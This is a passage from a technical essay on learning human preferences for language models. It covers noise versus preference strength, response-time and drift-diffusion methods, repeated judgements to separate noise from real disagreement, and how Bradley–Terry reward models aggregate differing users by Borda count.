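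Choices can still rule out some explanations. If one user's weights on accuracy and length are 2 and 1, noise alone could explain a second user's weights of 1 and 0.5, which are in the same ratio, but not weights of 1 and 2.

Comparing preference strength across people is harder, as an example from Hess shows. Suppose richer travellers will pay more to save an hour, either because money matters less to them or because time matters more. Both explanations can imply the same willingness to pay for each traveller, and they differ only in the overall size of the weights on money and time. An analyst can therefore tell them apart only by assuming that the random part of choice has the same variance for rich and poor travellers.

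The same ambiguity arises in language models. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) adapt direct preference optimisation by treating the multiplier β in σ(βΔr) as a random draw from a learned distribution. They call β "preference strength", although a low β could equally come from inattention. Their method improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on one 2.8-billion-parameter model but, like the better fit in the earlier debate, this gain is not evidence about whether β reflects preference strength or attention.

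### Adding response times

One remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches +b or −b. The average speed of accumulation, or drift, is the reward gap v. The boundary b measures caution, so a hasty person has a low one. The model implies

P(A over B) = σ(2bv)

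average decision time = b · tanh(bv) / v.

The noise scale is therefore 1/(2b), and the careful and careless users have boundaries of 0.5 and 0.125. Their choices are the same, but the careless user answers faster. With bv held fixed, the average time is proportional to b², so if the careful user takes 32 seconds on average, the careless one takes 2. Choices alone determine only the product bv, but choices and times together determine both b and v.

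*Preference Learning with Response Time* builds an orthogonal training loss on this model. Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 0.5, raising the reward gap from 4 to 6 increases how often A is chosen only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference that takes many comparisons to detect, but it shortens the average decision by 31%. The paper proves that for linear rewards, the variance of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance grows much more slowly when response times are included. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons, using response times cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at a boundary of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a boundary of 2.5. The loss from acting on the learned rewards fell by less, about 15% and 18%. All the choices and times were simulated, including those in a test on image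 preferences, where another reward model was used in place of people.

The method assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If the boundary is unknown, the method recovers only the reward divided by the boundary. This ratio is enough to rank answers but is misleading for comparing people. For the two users above, it differs by a factor of 16, although their true preferences differ by a factor of 4 and their choices alone suggest no difference.

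Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop the assumption of a shared reward and estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous people, even if each person makes only one choice. Their estimator codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones, and averages the results. If the boundary is known, the expected value of each person's weighted choice is exactly that person's reward gap. If it is unknown, they estimate it mainly from the fastest responses, which depend much more on the boundary than on the drift.

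The test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of the weights estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model. The direction of the weights was therefore off by about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The comparison covered only this direction, which reflects the trade-off between money and delay, and did not test whether response times recover how strongly people feel.

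The result also requires everyone to have the same boundary, which rules out the difference between the careful and careless users. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, their basic boundary estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population. A small group of hasty labellers could then make the method treat everyone as hasty and give almost no weight to careful people's slower answers. The researchers suggest estimating a separate boundary for each recorded group, such as each type of task or interface, but this does not help if people differ within a group.

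Reading time causes another problem, since someone may need a minute to read two long answers before weighing them. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary randomly or from person to person to future work. Without the correction, even a constant delay makes their boundary estimate grow without limit as the sample grows.

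Response times also distinguish preference strength from only one kind of carelessness, stopping too early. A distracted reader may instead gather noisier evidence. Both papers fix this noise at 1 for everyone, but doubling it has exactly the same effect on choices and times as halving both the drift and the boundary. A distracted reader with a strong preference can therefore look just like a focused, hastier reader with a weak one.

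### Adding ratings

Judgements of single answers can also fix the unit, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, which compares each answer with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Suppose the answer's value follows a bell curve with mean r and spread s, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two pass rates. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

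With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. If the pass rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is 1.

This works for comparing two users only if the thresholds mean the same thing to both. If the thresholds are labelled "acceptable" and "excellent", and one user sees the gap between them as four times as large as the other does, the calculation will hide a fourfold difference in their values. The paper reports better reward models on four data sets, but its threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Those labels set the unit using another model's scores and add no new evidence about how strongly any person feels.

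Annotators can also rate how much better one answer is than another. Khorasani and colleagues turn such ratings into margins, which are gaps the model is trained to exceed, and ask when known margins would determine the noise scale. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These are the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so the scale remains unknown. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no set of scores fits all three margins. Adding the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then recovers the scale, because the unknown rewards cancel and leave a known margin of 1.

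This result applies to exact model scores, whereas real data contain only choices and rough ratings of preference strength, usually for a single pair of answers per prompt. The researchers therefore fit one scale function across all prompts. They warn that it may not measure annotation noise and show that differences in answer length alone can produce different fitted scales. Their full method beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, with a reward model as judge. Because the method also adjusted for length and used the strength ratings, these results do not show that its noise estimates are accurate.

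### Modelling the annotator

A developer without extra answers can use assumptions about the people who gave the existing ones. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply a shared reward gap by a "rationality" score that depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or education. This is the same multiplier that MixDPO interprets as preference strength. The score is the sum of a part that the analyst knows in advance and a part learned from the data:

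rationality(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

The known part, ψ₀, sets the scale of the rewards, because without it doubling γ and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. The paper derives confidence intervals for the rewards, but its convergence proof requires the algorithm to start close to the true values.

The shared reward is a stronger assumption than it may appear. If the accountant and the learner compare two equally long answers, the accountant will usually choose the more accurate one, while the learner will choose at random. If the data contained only such pairs, the learner would get a rationality of zero. Someone who reliably preferred the answers that the shared reward ranks lower would get a negative score, which the researchers interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

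Cai and Li estimate attentiveness from users' own comparisons by drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If people prefer the stronger model's answers with average probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses them with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time appears fully attentive, and a user who picks it 55% of the time appears 25% attentive. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed across users, infers each user's level, and keeps only the labels from attentive users.

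The method needs a value for μ, because a high μ with low attention produces the same choices as a low μ with full attention. Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. That seems too few, because with 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.07. If the estimate were 0.7, a fully attentive user would appear only half attentive.

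Each user also has to supply a lot of data. When μ is 0.6, a user picks the stronger model only 5 percentage points more often with full attention than with half attention. It takes about 400 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors. Most users will never answer that many, so their estimates will depend heavily on other users' answers.

The method mainly measures agreement with the population. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers, and a user who wants short ones reads every pair carefully. This user may choose the weaker model's answers most of the time. Because η cannot fall below zero, the algorithm will then treat the user as inattentive and discard their labels.

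### When noise contains values

The random part of a choice, which all these methods treat as something to remove, often contains values the analyst did not measure. Fiebig and colleagues note that the random term can represent tastes for unobserved features of a product. Hess and Train define scale heterogeneity as variation in how much people respond to factors outside the model compared with those inside it.

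Suppose a user chooses answers mainly by whether they name their sources, but the model includes only accuracy and length. The user will appear careless, and the estimated noise will fall if the developer adds source-naming as a feature. Repeating a comparison helps distinguish such a user from a careless one, because someone who follows a feature missing from the model will tend to choose the same answer again, while someone who guesses will often switch.

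Fiebig and colleagues also found that differences between people mattered about twice as much in their medical data sets as in those about consumer products. Scale accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical decisions and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that complicated choices produce more variation in scale. People who choose erratically between medical tests probably still care about the result.

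Some people answer slowly or inconsistently because two of their values conflict. For example, someone might be choosing between a gentle and a frank version of a letter to a grieving friend. The gentle version is 3 units better on kindness and the frank one is 3 units better on honesty, with a noise scale of 1. The overall gap in value is zero, so this person chooses each version half the time. In the drift-diffusion model, their average decision time is b², the longest possible for a boundary of b. Someone with the same boundary who cares about neither kindness nor honesty would produce the same distribution of choices and decision times. Both response-time papers interpret slow answers as a sign that the options are close in value. This is correct for the overall gap, but it does not distinguish a torn person from an indifferent one.

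A third version of the letter could distinguish the torn person from the indifferent one. If it is as gentle as the first and as frank as the second, the torn person will choose it over either of them about 95% of the time, while the indifferent person will still choose it half the time. This test requires a version that improves on one value without losing any of the other, and a log of ordinary choices may not contain one.

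## Does disagreement between people mean noise or different values?

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two answers, and 500 choose each one. Perhaps the answers are so close that everyone wavers and might choose differently tomorrow, in which case a developer can average out their choices. Perhaps half the people always want every step and the other half always want brevity, so an average will fail many of them. Or perhaps nobody has a preference and people chose only because the form required it, so a developer can learn nothing from the comparison. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these situations, and they identify which extra questions can.

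For a single comparison, they code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and anything else as 0, including a tie, a refusal to answer or an inability to compare. Each person has a stable type z, which covers everything lasting about them, including their values, their habits and how they understand the task. Let a(z) be the chance that such a person answers 0, and let m(z), the person's lean, be their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. The model then has three quantities:

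μ = average of m(z), the average direction

τ = variance of m(z), the persistent disagreement

α = average of a(z), the share of non-binary responses.

If everyone has the same lean, τ is 0. If half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B, τ is 1.

### What forced choices leave open

When the form demands a choice, the model assumes that people with no preference flip a fair coin. The coin flips favour neither answer, so

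P(A) = (1 + μ)/2.

If each choice comes from a different, anonymous person, the data depend only on μ, the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B. When 70% choose A, μ is 0.4, and further choices only make the estimate of μ more precise.

Knowing μ does limit the other two quantities. Someone who has no preference a fraction a of the time can lean by at most 1 − a, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m², which equals μ² + τ, is also at most 1 − α. Together these give

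α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination within these limits is possible. They construct one population in which everyone is alike, so τ is 0, and another in which each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, which makes τ as large as possible. Mixing the two populations produces every value in between. If 70% choose A, α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ could be as high as 0.84.

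An even split leaves the most room:

| Population | μ | τ | α | What a person would do if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | Choose afresh, with even odds |
| Stable split in values | 0 | 1 | 0 | Give the same answer as before |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | Decline to choose, if allowed |

All three populations produce exactly the same distribution of forced choices. If a test uses these choices to tell two of the populations apart, its error rates under the two add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them, however large the sample.

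### Asking the same person twice

Now suppose each person answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent given the person's type. Multiply the two answers together, so that a match gives +1 and a mismatch gives −1. For a person with lean m, the product averages m², so across the population it averages μ² + τ. For answers from two different people, it averages μ². A product of this kind always averages 1 − 2D, where D is the chance of a mismatch, so

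D(between people) = (1 − μ²)/2

D(with oneself) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

D(between people) − D(with oneself) = τ/2.

If two people disagree 50% of the time and a person disagrees with their own earlier answer 10% of the time, the difference is 0.4 and τ is 0.8. These numbers fit a population in which half the members choose A about 95% of the time and the other half choose B about 95% of the time. If people also disagreed with themselves 50% of the time, τ would be 0.

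The same τ can still describe quite different populations. τ is 0.5 if half the people choose at random, a quarter always choose A and a quarter always choose B. It is also 0.5 if half the people choose A about 85% of the time and the other half choose B about 85% of the time. Two answers per person reveal only the mean and variance of people's probabilities of choosing A, so telling these populations apart requires asking each person the same question more than twice.

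Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats it takes to rank language models by their average value to users whose preferences differ. One comparison per user can be too few however many users there are, because the model that more people choose can have the lower average utility. The number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, but platforms usually collect fewer than even this. A January 2024 data set from LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user, including votes that were not repeats.

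### Letting people decline to choose

Repeats cannot distinguish pure noise from an absence of preference, because people disagree with themselves half the time in both cases. A developer can separate the two by adding a "no preference" button. The share of people who press it is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. The button alone cannot separate noise from a stable split, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both the button and repeats. In the example above, the repeats show that α is at most 0.2 but not its exact value.

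A single button for both "equal" and "cannot compare" also groups people who find two options equally good with people who are torn, like the person choosing between a gentle and a frank letter. Saravanan and colleagues show that responses from one button identify only the combined share of these two groups, while separate buttons identify each group's share.

It is optimistic to assume that undecided annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If half the annotators have no preference and choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, while the other half are evenly divided, the longer answer wins 75% of the choices even though μ is 0. Forced choices reveal μ + cα, where c runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly undecided people tend to choose A. If c is unknown, forced choices don't identify even the average direction. Randomising the order of the answers makes a habit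 of clicking the first one equivalent to a fair coin, but it doesn't correct a tendency to choose the longer one.

Ties can account for much of what looks like disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where judges compared research ideas, two human judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one judge saw a tie and the other had a preference. If the form had forced a choice and judges had broken ties at random, about half of those cases would have become opposite verdicts.

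People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% in expert judgements of visual appeal. An annotator who never declares a tie may have sharper preferences, or may feel that declaring one means not doing the job. Asking again with the tie option available would show whether the same people still avoid it, but not why they do.

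### Denoise, personalise or query

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three quantities into a rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should query, which means collecting richer feedback or holding back. If α is low but τ is above its own threshold, the developer should personalise. If both are low, the developer should denoise by treating the disagreement as random error around a shared preference. They check α first because it seems unwise to average people's answers or personalise to them when those people may have no preference.

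They tested the rule on 360 simulated questions with both thresholds at 0.15. A third of the questions had low τ and α (0.02 each), a third had a τ of 0.35, and a third had an α of 0.35. The three groups had the same values of μ, so their forced choices looked alike. Each question received 512 forced choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with a "no preference" button.

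With forced choices alone, the method fell back on denoising every question, which is right a third of the time. Adding repeats identified the questions to personalise but couldn't separate those to denoise from those to query. Adding the button instead identified the questions to query but couldn't separate those to denoise from those to personalise. Only using both recovered all three actions. The simulated answers came from the model itself, so this result only checks the algebra. Estimates of τ are also noisy. Even with 64 repeated pairs, the standard error is about 0.12, so roughly one in seven questions with a true τ of 0.02 would still have an estimate above the threshold.

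A formal guarantee takes far more data. To be 95% sure of the right action on one question, when τ and α are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds, the paper's bounds require about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 forced choices and 960 answers with the button. These bounds are conservative, but nobody will collect close to that much data for one question. Averaging over many questions is more realistic. The gap between the two disagreement rates equals τ/2 for each question, so doubling the average gap gives the average τ. That would show how much of the disagreement in a data set is persistent, though not which questions it comes from.

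Small minorities are a problem for the rule even when the estimates are perfect. If 97% of people always choose A and 3% always choose B, perhaps because A is unreadable with a screen reader, τ is only about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.15, the developer would denoise and treat the 3%'s choices as errors. A lower threshold would protect them, but the developer would also personalise more questions because of noise.

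### Where real disagreement seems to come from

*Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements to length, provides the largest body of evidence on real annotators. The study uses two data sets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

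From 100 diverging pairs in each data set, they developed a list of ten causes, which can overlap, in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
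| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref includes prompts from a data set about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter more there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

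I think this conclusion is plausible, but the data cannot establish it, because no annotator judged the same pair twice. If everyone had identical values and each person picked the worse answer about 12% of the time, four annotators would disagree on 39% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The researchers could see that two answers differed in length, but not whether the annotators who disagreed would have made the same choices again. The pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, are better evidence, because careless choices between nearly equal answers are less likely to produce strong preferences on both sides.

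Whatever the cause of the disagreement, ordinary reward models failed to detect it. Zhang and colleagues trained one on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap it predicted between two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favor one side's preference almost as strongly as if the annotators had agreed.

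The researchers also tested whether a small gap could flag contested pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reward models that give each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. The researchers' own models, which predict a distribution of scores for each answer, got between 0.58 and 0.65 and predicted preferred answers about as accurately as the single-score models. They are useful for finding contested pairs, but they learn the spread of scores from one judgement per person, so that spread mixes persistent disagreement with noise. Language models acting as judges did no better at recognising contested pairs in MultiPref, where one declared a winner for 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

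### Studies that ask again

To separate noise from persistent disagreement, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues argue for measuring whether annotators agree with themselves over time. Their systematic review found that language-processing research rarely reports this.

A recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, although the sample is small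 enough that this difference could be chance. We cannot calculate τ from these figures because each person judged only their own queries, so there is no rate of disagreement between people.

The researchers responded by keeping only the strong preferences for their reward model. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes mild preferences that people would have repeated.

People may remember their earlier choices even when those choices are hidden from them. Suppose everyone chooses at random the first time, then 80% remember their answer and repeat it while the rest choose at random again. People then disagree with themselves 10% of the time and with each other 50% of the time. The formula gives a τ of 0.8, as in the earlier example, although the true value is 0. If people instead learn something between sessions and change their minds, τ will look too small.

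*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Both changes make it harder for annotators to remember their earlier ratings, yet the ratings remained highly stable. But the annotators were rating how similar the two answers were, which may be easier to do consistently than saying which is better.

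Another approach looks for a pattern across different questions, so no question has to be repeated. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories overall and on several qualities. The qualities that best predicted the overall choice differed from reader to reader, which fits different priorities better than random error. Because the stories were different, readers could not have produced this pattern by remembering an earlier answer.

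Having people rate the same exchange more than once can show that their ratings are inconsistent, but it can't show why. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 involved no real opinion, 14 involved an opinion formed on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task and 1 reflected a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each type is. In one case, an annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive. Even if the annotator was torn between fairness and directness, Saravanan and colleagues' model would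 treat the inconsistency as noise.

### Lasting differences that are not values

A high τ shows that people differ in some lasting way, but not necessarily in their values. The annotators who read "helpful" in different ways would produce a high τ even if they wanted the same things from an assistant. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares pools of annotators in MultiPref and reports large disagreement between them on individual items. If one pool contains experts who spot errors that the other pool misses, each pool will answer consistently. The rule would then recommend personalising, and so giving wrong answers to the people who cannot spot the errors.

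Changing the conditions between repeats may expose a stable bias that exact repeats miss. *Whose Gold?* gave a language model judge the same 500 items twice, changing only the required answer format. The judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of them, while 146 verdicts moved from A to B and only 3 from B to A. With human annotators, a developer could reverse the order of the answers or replace "helpful" with a concrete description. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, and checking whether different groups respond differently to items meant to measure the same thing.

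These tests require a change that should make no difference to the person. Reversing the order of two answers usually qualifies, but shortening one does not, because a learner who needs every step would have a good reason to switch to the other.

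## What does one reward model learn from people who differ?

Most preference datasets contain neither repeated questions nor a "no preference" option, so developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one score to each answer. Suppose 70% of an assistant's users mildly prefer a short answer, and the other 30% are learners who badly need the long one. Everyone's choices have a noise scale of 1.

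| Group | Share of users | Reward gap in favour of the short answer | Chooses the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Learners | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.5 on average | 51.7% |

The long answer is better by 0.5 on average, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But the short answer wins 51.7% of the choices, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data scores it about 0.07 higher. A language model trained on that score will learn to favour short answers for everyone. The learners choose the long answer 98% of the time, but the pooled model treats their strong preference as noise, because a gap of 0.07 implies that people choose almost at random.

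This would hardly change if the learners needed the long answer more. If their gap were 40 instead of 4, the long answer would be better by 11.3 on average, but the short one would still win 51.2% of the choices.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is the group a user belongs to. Their example is a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training leads the assistant to omit information that poorer students need.

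A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method on preferences from people who differ provably ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating another option. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally common in the data and that the model can give each option any score.

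To see why it holds, write û(a) for the fitted score of option a and p(a, c) for the share of choices that a wins against c. At the best fit, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which gives

Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other option c. The model's predicted wins for each option therefore equal its actual wins. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself. The left side becomes the sum of σ(x − û(c)) over all the options, evaluated at x = û(a). This is the same rising function of x for every option, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

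Borda count picks the option that wins more often when there are only two, but with three its choice can differ from both the majority's choice and the option with the highest average utility. This happens in the following example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, where users always choose the answer they value more.

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average chance of beating another answer |
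|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the pooled model ranks B first because B beats C so often. This also gives A's supporters a reason to misreport their preferences, since A would come first if more than a sixth of them falsely chose C over B.

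Borda count can also favour a compromise that no group values highly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equal-sized groups judge summaries. The first group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third values them at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others and so ranks first by Borda count.

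The ranking also depends on which options people compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the pooled model's top answer changes when a third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%. They also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

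Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain the source of this dependence. Pairwise data encode one choice probability for each pair, and training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to those probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The weights make no difference if a single set of scores fits every pair exactly. A mixture of people with different preferences generally has no such set of scores, so a routine decision about how often to sample each pair can determine whose preference the model learns.

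Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion as a weighting of people. If the feature differences between options follow a bell curve, pooled training recovers an average of users' preferences, weighting each user by the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p). For the pair at the start of this section, that variance is 0.20 for a majority user and 0.02 for a learner. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the users with the strongest preferences. I think this goes too far, because in their formula the weight shrinks only about as fast as the preference grows, so a user's total influence levels off instead of vanishing.

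### What anonymous choices leave out

A better algorithm cannot recover average utility from the same data. If everyone in a second population preferred the short answer by 0.07, they would also choose it 51.7% of the time. The two populations' data would look exactly the same, even though average utility favours the short answer only in the second population. Any method must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them.

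Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for people who always choose the option they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice curve, including the logistic one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing A over B is σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

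(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 4 this is 2.07, so for every method there is a population where it achieves less than half the available average utility.

Standard training does worse, with distortion of at least about β when β is large. That distortion can grow exponentially with β once developers limit how far the language model may move from its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that trains a model to win as many comparisons as possible against any rival model, keeps distortion close to β/2. These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about typical data. Nash learning would also pick the short answer in the 70–30 example, because that answer wins more often.

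### The sign estimator

With anonymous data, we have to assume something about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that differences from the average are symmetric, so for every user who values an answer more than average, another values it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the answer that users choose more than half the time in a pair always has the higher average utility.

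Their sign estimator uses this by changing the training loss. Standard training fits the probability of each choice, while the sign estimator only maximizes how often the chosen answer ranks above the rejected one. In the example with answers A, B and C, it would rank A first, because the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. To simulate each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, over 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The sign estimator disagreed with this average on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 41° for the sign estimator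 and 63° for standard training. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But any two of them typically differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of choosing an answer, so this is a weak test of how the method handles a minority with very different needs. The 70–30 example is far from symmetric, since the majority's gap is 1.5 above the average and the learners' gap is 3.5 below it, and there the sign estimator also ranks the short answer first.

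The method also learns slowly, with an error bound that shrinks like n^(−1/3). According to the summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method predicts preferences better than standard training on real human feedback. That is useful evidence, but as the 70–30 example shows, a model can predict choices well without recovering average utility.

### Linking one person's answers

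Repeated answers from the same person reveal how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimisation. If d is the average reward gap and V is the variance of the gap across users, then

average chance of choosing A ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V.

Standard training leaves out the second term. The correction works best when users differ only modestly. In the 70–30 example they differ too much, and the corrected gap closest to the pooled one is about 0.12, which still favours the short answer. In a simulation, Shirali and colleagues found that making the correction larger than the theory implies brought the model closer to the right one.

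More repeats help. Aiyer and Shao estimate each user's reward gap from W wins in d repeats as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, then average over users. With unlimited users, this estimate favours the short answer in the 70–30 example with up to four repeats and the long answer with five or more, but platforms rarely collect that many repeats. Echenique and colleagues showed that response times can be used instead, without user identities, provided that everyone is equally cautious.

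Another way to recover the average is to use a panel with members from every group. Suppose seven majority users and three learners judge the two answers, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel favors the long answer over the short one are the product of the members' odds, e^(3×4 − 7×1) = e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Dividing the exponent by the ten panel members gives the average gap of 0.5, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

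Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on choices. With more than three types of user, any such method that reliably finds the best model for the average user must discard every case of disagreement. In a test with three simulated types who liked different lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They redrew the simulated users' choices until the users agreed, so the test does not reflect the cost of collecting such labels from people. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

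### Distributions instead of single scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for detecting hidden context without recording who made each choice. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version uses a bell curve with mean μ and spread s, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores. The spread is meant to represent variation due to hidden context, so it does not disappear as the data grow.

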